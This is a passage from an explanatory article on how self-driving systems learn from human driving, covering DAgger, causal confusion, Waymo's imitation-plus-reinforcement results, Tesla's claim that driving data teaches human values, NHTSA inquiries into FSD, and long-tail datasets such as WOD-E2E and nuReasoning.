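A better remedy is to show the network how to recover from situations it gets itself into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a way to do this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The network first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then drives, and an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches. The researchers add these answers to the original data, retrain the network and repeat the process.

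The researchers tested DAgger in a racing game with a track that floats in space, where karts can fall off the edge. When the network learned only from human laps, adding more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed the driver recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. Each round used about one lap of data.

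With enough rounds, the extra cost has a bound of roughly

u·ε·T

Here ε is the error rate in situations the network itself reaches, and u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a step or two, u is about 2 and the bound in the example is 0.2 bad steps. If nobody can undo the error, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 10 again.

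DAgger should therefore help a lot with lane drift, which a driver can easily correct, but less in urgent conflicts. If a car brakes a second late for a pedestrian 20 metres away, an expert who takes over may be unable to avoid the collision.

It is also hard to use on real roads, because someone has to let a half-trained car get into trouble to find out what it does. ChauffeurNet's artificial disturbances were partly a way to avoid this. They gave the network examples of recovery without endangering a driver, but only from the kinds of error the researchers thought to create.

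### Copying the action without the reason

A network can also learn to take the right action for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking in the recordings very accurately from the light alone. When the network drives, however, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light may not brake for a pedestrian. Covering the dashboard makes the network drive better, even though it has less information.

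Engineers can cover a dashboard, but the car's recent movement is a similar clue and is often useful. Wang and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, found that a network given the car's past path predicted human driving better than one without it. But when the two networks drove in a realistic video game, the one given the past path covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision figures varied so much that they prove little on their own.

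Bansal and colleagues expected this problem. Human drivers slow down before a stop sign, so a network could learn to stop only when it is already slowing down, and would then never begin to brake. They hid the car's past movement in half of the training examples, then tested the network in 20 scenes with and without a stop sign, and it responded correctly every time.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a similar fault in cars that had already stopped, which they call the inertia problem. If a 30-second wait at a red light is recorded at ten frames a second, the right prediction is that the car will stay still in 299 of the 300 frames and set off in only one. A network that learns "a stationary car stays stationary" is right in 99.7% of these frames, but it never drives away from the light.

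Networks trained on 10 hours of simulated driving produced most of the best results, compared with those trained on 2, 50 and 100 hours. With more training data, a larger share of trips failed because the car would not move. All the recordings came from one simulated town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the later hours mostly repeated the earlier ones. Even at an average of 15 km/h, a car would drive more than 500 times the length of the town's roads in 100 hours. A more varied dataset might not have had the same effect.

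The demonstrations came from a program that knew the exact position of everything nearby and braked for pedestrians, so bad human driving did not cause the network's failures. Training the network to estimate its own speed from the camera image reduced the inertia problem but did not remove it. In an unfamiliar town and new weather, the improved network completed 90% of trips on empty streets and 24% in dense traffic.

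Causal confusion also makes it harder for a network to learn caution from human drivers, such as slowing down beside a queue of cars at a school. The network could learn that a slowing car keeps slowing, without connecting the lower speed to the queue. It would then predict the recordings well but still drive past an unfamiliar school at full speed. To rule this out, engineers would have to change something in the scene, such as removing the queue, and see whether the network's speed changed.

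### What a reward adds

Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a network trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The network learned from over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco and from a simple reward in simulation, which fell when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road.

To find hard scenes, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which recordings would lead to a collision or near miss if Waymo's planning software drove them again in simulation. They then tested four kinds of training on ten-second scenes, counting a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. All four networks learned from the hardest 10% of the training scenes:

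| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The paper's headline result is that, on the hardest scenes, the combined network had over 38% fewer failures than imitation in simulation. It had 55% fewer than plain behaviour cloning. Across all scenes, imitation in simulation failed slightly less often than the combined network, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The reward therefore helped most where good demonstrations were scarce.

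The combined network also covered less distance, so some of the improvement may come from slower driving. Slower driving can't explain all of it, because the network with no imitation was slower still and failed more often. However, the simulated traffic followed recorded paths and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined network, 15 happened because another car drove into the network's car after it had departed from the recording. A real driver might have avoided those collisions.

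The reward provided information that the recordings lacked. A recording shows what one driver did and what happened next, but not what would have happened if the driver had braked later or steered left. A recording of an uneventful drive also doesn't show how bad a collision would have been. In simulation, the network could try the alternatives and receive a lower score for the dangerous ones. Imitation barely penalizes a path that scrapes a parked car, because that path can be almost identical to the human one. Clipping an object at the side made up 16 of 40 sampled failures for imitation in simulation and eight of 40 for the combined network.

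But a reward covers only what its designers include, and this one had no term for lanes. Seven of the combined network's 40 failures involved moving into another lane at the wrong time, compared with none of the 40 failures from imitation alone. The researchers relied on the human recordings to teach lane discipline, traffic rules and smooth driving because these are hard to write as a formula. Without the recordings, the network swerved and accelerated abruptly.

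Even a reward with only two terms is hard to balance. Suppose a car earns one point for each metre of progress and loses 1,000 for a collision. It should then squeeze through a gap to gain 10 metres even if the chance of a collision is just under 1%, a risk no passenger would accept. Raising the penalty to a million lowers the acceptable chance to one in 100,000, but the car may then wait indefinitely for a gap at a busy junction. Waymo's researchers found the same trade-off when they added a reward for progress. A small reward got the car further with little loss of safety, but a large one made it perform worse.

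The 2022 collision reward would also be of little use in a true dilemma, because it depended only on distance, not on the speed of an impact or how many people it might hurt.

### What more data has changed

ChauffeurNet's dataset is tiny by current standards. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of human driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 300 times as much. They trained networks of many sizes to predict the movements of everyone in a scene, adapted them to drive the car, and tested them in closed loop. The number of failures fell along a curve of the form

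η = a·C^(−b) + K

where η is the number of failures, C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and K are constants fitted to the results. To make the best use of ten times as much computing, the researchers would need a network about four times as large and nearly three times as much data.

This is good evidence that copying improves predictably with scale, at least up to a point. But the constant K is a floor that more computing would not lower. The networks' prediction errors also seemed to level off, and Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether this is because people drive unpredictably or because the data and the software's view of the road are limited.

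A network counted as failing if it caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver did. Some of the improvement could therefore come from matching people's pace more closely. The dataset also probably contains few crashes, the cases that matter most here, since 5.6 million miles would include only about 23 police-reportable crashes at the average human rate.

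Baniodeh and colleagues found that open-loop and closed-loop results improved together, which seems to contradict the ChauffeurNet experiment. The findings probably differ because the teams compared different things. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks of different sizes in the same way, so the larger ones did better on both tests. Bansal and colleagues changed what the training rewarded, and their best model was deliberately trained to copy human drivers less closely.

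A planned path can be close to a human driver's and still be dangerous. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared planned paths with a human driver's in 151 rare or difficult scenes. People, with help from AI models, judged whether each plan introduced a threat that the human path did not. They found such threats in 65% of scenes for Poutine, a leading planner, and in 51% for RAP, another leading planner. Yet Poutine's paths were closer to the human ones, with an average gap of 2.44 metres over five seconds, against 2.62 for RAP.

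Those percentages overstate the danger, because the researchers asked people to mark every plausible threat and counted poor-quality driving as one. Collision threats appeared in 17% of Poutine's plans and 9% of RAP's, which are still high rates for paths that score well on similarity to a human driver.

Findings from other studies differ on when extra data stops helping. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites work by Naumann and colleagues which found that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Each doubling then adds roughly the same gain, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours helps about as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes for planners that output a single path, but not for diffusion planners, which can generate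 several plausible paths, even with the study's largest dataset. One possible reason is that single-path planners, like the network that would creep past a stopped school bus, tend to average different human choices.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared copying human drivers with closed-loop training. The behaviour-cloning network improved little after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of driving. A network trained by reinforcement learning on at most 10,000 scenes collided far less often and got 99% of the way to its goals on average. It needed fewer recordings because it could replay each scene many times and learn from its own errors. The scenes had no traffic lights, which made the task easier than city driving.

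To examine what the networks had learned about other vehicles, the researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from a network's internal signals where a nearby car would be one to four seconds later. If the classifier predicts this much better from the internal signals than from the raw input, the network has probably learned something about where that car is going. With more data, the networks got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they often detected the dangerous car too late. The networks also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, so they were probably still relying partly on misleading cues.

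When Jeon and colleagues corrected a wrong prediction inside a network, its planned path often became safer. In those cases, the network could plan a safe response but had not detected in time that it needed one. The researchers measured the improvement in plans they read from the network's internal signals, so the correction might do less for a car on the road.

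## Tesla's claim that human driving data teaches human values

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, believes that human driving data can teach a car what people care about as well as how they steer and brake. In an October 2025 post on X, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he wrote that "self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with human ones. If he is right, data from ordinary driving could teach a car some of the judgement it needs in a true dilemma.

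Tesla sells car owners driving software called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. Tesla also runs driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas. For years, FSD relied partly on driving commands written by engineers. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla replaced them with an end-to-end network in 2024, first in cities and by the end of September on highways too.

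### Values that are hard to write down

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) says that Tesla gave up its modular design partly because engineers could not put human preferences into code. For example, a car that brakes too early for an obstacle wastes time, one that brakes too late has to brake uncomfortably hard, and the right moment changes with speed.

His main example is a clip of a Tesla that moves into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would conflict with a rule against driving through puddles, and which should take priority depends on whether anyone is coming and how much of the road ahead is visible. In another clip, a Tesla waits for a line of chickens to cross, including one that has fallen behind. A third Tesla reverses and drives around some geese because they are standing still.

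He repeated the argument in two talks called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), given in February and June. In June, he rejected the idea that professors made up such problems.

He is probably right that engineers would struggle to write a good rule for every puddle and chicken. But calling these cases "mini-trolley problems" is misleading because, unlike in a true dilemma, the car always has a harmless option. It can slow down and drive through the puddle, or wait.

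In Elluswamy's most impressive clip, a car ahead of a Tesla loses control on a highway, hits the barrier and bounces back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla starts braking before the other car reaches the barrier. It slows at about 4 metres per second squared, or 9 mph every second.

Elluswamy says the network predicted that the car would bounce back. It could have learned a simpler rule, such as slowing down whenever a car ahead turns unusually sharply, which would have worked just as well here. Either way, the clip shows the network anticipating danger in an urgent conflict where braking was clearly right and it didn't have to weigh one person's safety against another's.

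Tesla also chose the clips. If its cars had met 1,000 spinning vehicles and responded well to only one in ten, the company would still have 100 good clips to pick from. The clip also doesn't show how often the software brakes this hard behind a car that is only changing lanes.

### How Tesla finds rare recordings

Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet can produce about 500 years of driving data a day, or 4.4 million hours. This is about ten times as much as in the dataset that Baniodeh and colleagues used at Waymo. Tesla can't store it all, and most of it shows uneventful highway driving, so the company tries to identify the useful parts before collecting them.

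He describes three ways to do this. Engineers can set a trigger for something specific, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road. They can train small networks to look for a particular kind of scene. They can also compare what the driving model predicted with what happened next, since a large gap suggests the scene was new to the model. Many of the resulting clips come from cars that people were driving themselves.

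This largely fixes the shortage of emergencies. At an average of 30 mph, 4.4 million hours is about 130 million miles. The VTTI figures seem to imply that adults have nine near-crashes per 100,000 miles, and at that rate the fleet would record about 12,000 a day. True dilemmas would still be scarce, at about six a year if the guess of one fatal dilemma per 7.5 billion miles is right.

Selecting rare events also makes them look more common than they are. Suppose that one abrupt swerve in 1,000 ends in a crash, and that Tesla keeps every crash but only one in 100 of the harmless swerves. Out of 100,000 swerves, it would keep 100 crashes and 999 harmless ones. Crashes would follow 9% of the swerves in the training data, about 90 times the true share. A network trained on that data without correction could learn to brake hard far too often. Engineers can compensate by giving the crashes less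 weight, but they need to know how many harmless swerves they discarded.

### What the puddle reveals

A driver's choice at a puddle does contain some information about values. Let p be the extra chance of a crash from using the oncoming lane, M the harm done by a crash and c the cost of driving through the puddle. Crossing is worthwhile if

p·M < c, or M/c < 1/p

If drivers cross when the risk is one in a million, they are treating a crash as less than 1,000,000 times as bad as the puddle. If they refuse when the risk is one in 10,000, they are treating it as more than 10,000 times as bad. Recordings of more drivers facing risks between these two could narrow the range.

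This assumes that drivers judge the risk correctly. If they cross when the real risk of a crash is one in 100,000 because they think it is one in a million, the recordings will make them look ten times more willing to risk a crash than they are.

The ratio also says nothing about how to divide risk between two people. A head-on crash endangers both drivers at once, so M is a sum:

M = M(self) + M(other)

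If a crash counts as much as 100,000 puddles to a driver, they may be giving 50,000 to their own safety and 50,000 to the stranger's, or 90,000 to their own and 10,000 to the stranger's. Both splits would produce exactly the same behaviour at every puddle. But drivers with these different weightings would choose differently in a true dilemma, where the car might have to protect one person at the expense of the other.

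Other kinds of ordinary driving are more informative. A driver who moves out to pass a cyclist gives the cyclist more room but gets closer to oncoming traffic. With enough recordings of this, researchers could estimate how much extra risk drivers accept to make a cyclist safer. Elluswamy's case would be stronger if he used this example. But the estimate would come from people protecting themselves, and it is not obvious that a car should favour its passengers as much as drivers favour themselves, or how the estimate would apply to a robotaxi with no passengers.

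A network can also copy the choices without learning the ratio. Suppose that avoiding the puddle means spending four seconds in the oncoming lane at 30 mph. The car covers 54 metres in that time, and so does an oncoming car at the same speed, so the driver needs about 107 metres of clear road. On most straight roads, drivers can see farther than that, so the risk is usually low when no oncoming car is in view. A network could do well on recordings from those roads by learning to cross whenever it sees no oncoming car. Before a bend with only 60 metres of road in view, the same network might drive into the path of a car it could not yet see.

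Elluswamy recognizes that visibility matters, and a network could learn this from drivers who stay in their lane before bends. The clip doesn't show whether Tesla's network did, because the car could see far ahead. Engineers could shorten the view in simulation and see how short it must be before the car stays in its lane. They could then make the puddle deeper and see whether the car takes more risk to avoid it. Tesla could run these tests with its network that generates realistic video for all eight of a car's cameras. In his talks, Elluswamy shows this network generating a scene in which another vehicle cuts across the Tesla's path, but he doesn't report tests like these.

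### Bad habits in the data

As with stopped school buses, a network that learns the most common action can ignore a few reckless drivers. This would help reconcile Elluswamy's argument with his remark in June 2026 that some people "do horrible things for no good reason" at the wheel and that FSD does not.

Bad habits that most people share are harder to remove. InsideEVs reported that in a 2023 demonstration of an early end-to-end version of FSD, the car slowed at a stop sign but never stopped completely. Elluswamy said that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people come to a full stop. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

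At that rate, 10,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs would contain 50 full stops and 9,950 rolling ones. To give both kinds equal influence, engineers would have to count each full stop 199 times or discard nearly all the rolling ones. A fleet as large as Tesla's can easily supply more full stops, but the recordings don't show that full stops are the ones to copy. Tesla took that preference from the law and imposed it on the data.

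Tesla's engineers had written rolling stops, a common human habit, into the software as a rule, so the company's 2022 recall over them is not evidence that a network learned the habit from recordings. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a feature, introduced in October 2020, that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. It worked only if the driver had enabled it and seven conditions were met, including good visibility, no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby, and speed limits of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction.

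Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the feature when it recalled 53,822 cars, and Musk said there were "no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). His defence raises a fair question about which human values a car should learn. Most drivers seem to think rolling through an empty junction is acceptable, even though it is illegal. Someone has to decide whether the car should follow common practice or the law, and more recordings would only confirm what most drivers do.

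On its *Article 39* page, which explains where FSD departs from a UN regulation on driver assistance, Tesla says its network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". That is a sensible aim, but it requires a standard of quality before training starts. Elluswamy also mentions rewards and reinforcement learning in simulation, which add further values that Tesla's engineers choose. He warns that a network trained only on drivers' recordings can do very well in open-loop tests and still drive badly, as the work on compounding errors would predict.

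### The federal inquiries

Tesla's recall of nearly 363,000 cars in February 2023 also came before the switch to end-to-end software. Fortune (2023) reported that FSD could drive straight from turn-only lanes, or fail to stop completely or keep to speed limits. Some of these problems reappear in newer complaints.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. The reports mostly concern cars that ran red lights or moved into opposing lanes. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had run a red light.

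The puddle clip shows the network entering the oncoming lane when it was safe to do so. But NHTSA counted 22 reports of cars making similar movements in the wrong place, by turning into an opposing lane, crossing a double yellow line or trying to enter a road the wrong way. The clip and the reports don't show how often the software makes the right decision.

Imitation of bad drivers doesn't explain the red-light cases very well. Some of the cars appear to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red, which few people do deliberately. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so something about that junction, such as the position of its lights, may have caused the errors. Tesla has since taken action there. The investigation also covers older versions of FSD, so some of the violations may be unrelated to end-to-end training.

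By December, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month with FSD switched on, and whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. With the mileage figures, the agency could calculate a rate per mile. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until February 23 to provide the figures. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to mid-October 2026 and lists no recall or closure in this case.

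In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into poor visibility to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall, and extended it to 3.2 million vehicles. The agency had found nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that conditions such as glare had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* adds that a later Tesla update would have affected only three of the nine. Better values would not have helped in these crashes, because in each the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

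NHTSA has closed one of its other inquiries, into the feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla remotely. The car in the geese clip was using that feature. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported the closure in April.

The newest case bears more directly on whether the software copies human habits. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, which the agency began to evaluate on October 9. It cites four reports and no crashes, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. Many people speed in school zones, so a network could learn to do the same from recordings of their driving. But the software might instead have missed a sign, and four reports aren't enough to tell which happened.

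### Waymo's objection

Waymo's engineers think a single network should not control the car unchecked. Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Waymo therefore uses a separate AI-based checker, which it calls a validation layer, that can block any path the main network proposes.

The two companies' designs are more alike than this argument suggests. Waymo also trains its main model end to end, so training can adjust every earlier stage in response to errors in the final driving. But the model also produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which the validation layer can use while the car is driving. Elluswamy says that Tesla's network can produce similar outputs, mainly for training and finding faults. Tesla's cars also run copies of the network on two chips that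 check each other. This protects against a broken chip, but both copies are likely to make the same mistake.

How much a separate check helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles and the checker misses one in 100 of them. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million miles. But if half of the dangerous paths come from something neither can detect, such as a cyclist hidden by glare, the checker misses all of those. The check then only about halves the risk, and a dangerous path gets through about once every 200,000 miles.

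Waymo calls its layer independent, but it also says the main model supplies some of the validation signals, so the two probably share some errors. A check against traffic law also can't work properly if the car has the wrong facts. A month after Waymo described the layer in December 2025, one of its cars drove past a loading school bus in Austin because a remote agent had given it the wrong answer.

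The validation layer doesn't remove Elluswamy's problem either. If it blocked every path that crossed the centre line, the car could never go around the puddle. If it allowed some crossings, engineers would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the kind of judgement he says is hard to write in code. They would only need to set an outer limit, though, and the network could find a comfortable path within it. In a true dilemma, every path risks a collision, so a layer that only blocks paths would leave the car with none. The layer would also need to rank the paths.

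Waymo now has far more driverless miles than manual ones, so it depends less on human examples. But someone at Waymo still has to decide how its automated critic should judge safety, legality, progress and comfort, much as someone at Tesla has to decide which drivers its system should copy.

### What outsiders can check

Both companies have money at stake in this dispute. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and have no lidar, and the company charges American owners $99 a month for FSD. Elluswamy told his audience in June that anyone without a Tesla should buy one. Waymo has spent more than 15 years on a slower and more expensive approach. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with its head start.

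The study by Teoh and colleagues provides an outside check on Waymo's crash rates, but Elluswamy's main safety figure comes from Tesla. He says that, over 10 billion miles, FSD has been twice as safe as people driving Teslas manually with the safety features on. But drivers supervise FSD and prevent some of its crashes, so the figure describes the software and the driver together. Drivers also choose when to use FSD and may switch it off in difficult conditions. Tesla cautions on its *Article 39* page that its comparisons show associations, not causes.

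Even reliable crash rates would not show whether a car has learned human values. Two systems could injure the same number of people even if one consistently protected its passengers at the expense of cyclists. Checking for this would require records of how each car moved and whom it put at risk.

The public records on FSD contain much less than that. NHTSA (2025) began an audit in August 2025 to find out why Tesla had submitted crash reports late. Tesla blamed a data collection fault, which it said it had since fixed. In the visibility investigation, the agency said limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on that investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

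Hill and Parkinson (November 2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was reportedly switched on. The federal records of these crashes are redacted too, so it is hard for anyone outside Tesla or the agency to tell whether the software misread the road, made a poor choice or played no part.

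## Long-tail datasets and reasoning models

"The long tail" is engineers' term for the many kinds of situations that are each rare but together common. Tesla keeps its clips of such situations private, but Waymo and Motional, another driverless-car company, have published collections. Other researchers have begun to create rare events artificially, and the chip maker Nvidia has built driving models that generate a written reason before choosing a path.

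### The curse of rarity

A network learns little about emergencies from ordinary driving, however much of it engineers collect. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that this is both because emergencies carry little weight in training and because ordinary moments add noise, which can hide what the network could learn from the emergencies.

During training, each recorded moment pushes the network a small step in some direction. Suppose every push is +1 or −1, and +1 makes the network brake earlier for a hazard. In ordinary moments, the two are equally common and average out to zero. One moment in 10,000 is critical, and its push is always +1.

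A batch of a million moments then contains 100 critical ones, whose pushes add up to +100. The other 999,900 pushes are random, and their sum typically misses zero by about the square root of their number, or 1,000. The noise is ten times as large as the signal, so the network moves in the wrong direction about 46% of the time. If it trained on the 100 critical moments alone, it would move in the right direction every time.

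Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If ρ is the share of critical moments, and the pushes are about as large in both kinds of moment, then

variance using all moments ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical ones

With ρ at one in 10,000, the variance is at least 10,000 times as large. More data helps only slowly, because in the example the signal grows in proportion to the number of moments n and the noise in proportion to √n. The two are equal when n = 1/ρ², or 100 million moments. If critical moments were ten times rarer, they would be equal at 10 billion moments.

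The obvious remedy is to pick out the critical moments, but they are hard to identify. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash. Much of the recording before a crash may also contain nothing critical.

The proof assumes that, on average, the network learns nothing from ordinary moments. That is reasonable for emergency braking but not for anticipation. A driver who slows down beside a queue of cars at a school does so in an ordinary moment, which a dataset of only emergencies would leave out.

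### How people score rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's public dataset of 4,021 rare or difficult driving segments. The paper reports a total length of about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would total about 22 hours.

To show how rare these scenes are, the researchers searched 6.4 million miles of recordings. Software looked for events such as road closures, cyclists losing control and furniture in the road, and kept 6,888 miles. People then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. An average American driving 25 miles a day would cover about three such miles a year. True dilemmas are much rarer. At the guessed rate of one fatal dilemma per 7.5 billion miles, a search of this size would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one.

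For part of the dataset, Waymo had people judge several possible paths, because the recorded one may not be the only good response. The raters first find the moment when the car must decide what to do. A model then generates up to 64 paths, software narrows them to about a dozen varied ones, and the raters choose three, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a safety problem, a slow reaction or a broken law, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving.

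A planner earns a high score by staying close to a path that the raters liked. For each rated path, the score is

s × 0.1^(max(r − 1, 0))

where s is the raters' score and r is the planner's distance from that path divided by the distance allowed. At 25 mph or more, the planner may be 1 metre to the side after three seconds. If it is 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point path, it scores 6.3. The planner keeps its best score from the three paths, averaged over two points in time, and never gets less than 4.

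The scale works for comparing sensible manoeuvres but is a poor measure of harm. Under the written rules, a path whose only fault is causing a collision loses two points, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults. Because the minimum score is 4, a planner that hits a cyclist can also get the same score as one that takes a safe path the raters never considered.

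Xu and colleagues do not report how often raters preferred another path to the one the car had taken, and that figure would not show how often raters disagreed with human drivers, because the recordings mix manual and automated driving. But among 19 planners that other teams submitted, those closest to a single reference path often did not get the best scores from the raters, which is further evidence that copying a path closely is different from driving well.

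Poutine scored 7.99, the highest of the planners the paper describes, but it also introduced new threats in 65% of the rare scenes that Sun and colleagues examined. Poutine reasons in words before it plans, but so does AutoVLA, which scored 7.56. Swin-Trajectory, a small network with no language model, scored 7.54. Xu and colleagues credit much of Poutine's lead to reinforcement learning that used the raters' score as the reward. That is plausible, though the planners also differed in their training data. If they are right, Poutine benefited from learning from people's ratings of driving as well as from human driving data.

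### Adding reasons to recordings

Motional's nuReasoning dataset is larger and less selective. Kannan (2026), a vice president at the company, says in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that it contains 20,000 clips, or 105 hours, from 10,000 hours of human driving. Motional therefore kept about 1% of its recordings, over 30 times the share that passed Waymo's filter. The clips include wrong-way drivers and animals, but also construction zones and bad weather, which most drivers encounter fairly often.

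The main addition is 247,000 written annotations, about 12 per clip. Some describe where things are, some explain why a decision was appropriate, and others cover what might have happened if the car had acted differently. *nuReasoning* (2026), the accompanying paper, says that people checked the annotations. Those of the third kind are still judgements about events that never took place, so a reviewer can reject an implausible one but can't check it against a recording.

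### Manufacturing a collision course

If recordings contain too few emergencies, researchers can turn ordinary scenes into dangerous ones. Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, rebuilt 53 recorded street scenes as editable 3D models. They then moved one of the recorded vehicles into the self-driving car's path, usually timing it so that the two would collide if the car drove as the human had. A path-finding program worked out how the car could escape by braking or swerving.

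The researchers trained two existing planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 of these emergencies mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. They tested the planners in open loop on 20 new emergencies and in closed loop on NeuroNCAP, a separate set of simulated collision courses:

| Planner | Distance from the reference path after 3 seconds (open-loop) | Collisions at 3 seconds (open-loop) | Collisions (closed-loop) |
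|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 16.77 m | 9.6% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, after | 1.99 m | 3.6% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, before | 1.97 m | 10.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, after | 2.39 m | 7.7% | 28.2% |

UniAD improved greatly in open loop but barely in closed loop. SparseDrive moved further from the reference paths, yet its closed-loop collisions fell by nearly half. As with ChauffeurNet, the version that stayed closer to the reference paths drove worse.

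SparseDrive chooses from a set of path shapes, and the researchers added nine taken from the manufactured emergencies. The larger set alone raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the improvement came from training. UniAD has no such set, which Theocharous and colleagues suggest as a reason for its weaker result, but they did not test this.

The 28.2% figure may be a little flattering. The researchers used the version of SparseDrive from the point in training when its closed-loop performance peaked. If they measured that performance on NeuroNCAP, they chose the version that did best on the test itself. SparseDrive also became less like a human driver on ordinary roads, where its distance from the recorded path after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

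A program calculated every escape in these emergencies, so they contain no human judgement about what to do. They also contain no true dilemmas, because the program rejects any collision course that has no feasible way out.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, started from real rare events instead. Dashboard cameras record many of these, but usually only from the front, while driving models need views to the sides as well. Their software estimates how the car moved and generates video for the missing cameras. They used the results to train Alpamayo R1, one of Nvidia's reasoning models, and tested it in closed loop on rare scenes:

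| Extra training | Collision rate | Driving score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0% | 0.764 |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0% | 0.748 |
| Generated side views, with Waymo's rare clips added | 5.6% | 0.748 |

Most of the improvement came from the randomly chosen drives, which may have helped the model adapt to the test's cameras and format more than they helped it learn about emergencies. The rare events account for only the last, small drop in the collision rate, from 11.1% to zero. The percentages fit a test of about 18 scenes, although the paper reports 53. With 18 scenes, the rare events would have prevented collisions in two, and a model with a true collision rate of 15% would still have about a 5% chance of having no collisions.

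The collision rate rose again with Waymo's clips, perhaps because they didn't include the right kind of rare event. The collisions were at complex intersections, where the test scenes include workers or police officers directing traffic. Liu and colleagues found 62 examples of people directing traffic in Nvidia's rare clips and none in Waymo's. Their explanation is reasonable, but the increase probably comes from a single scene.

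### A model that writes down its reasons

Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, which means a vision-language model with a second network, the action expert, that drives the car. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains how it works. The vision-language model receives camera images, the car's recent movement and a text prompt. It writes a short "Chain of Causation" that connects a driving decision to its causes, for example that the car should slow down because a worker ahead is holding up a stop sign. The action expert then produces the acceleration and steering for the next few seconds.

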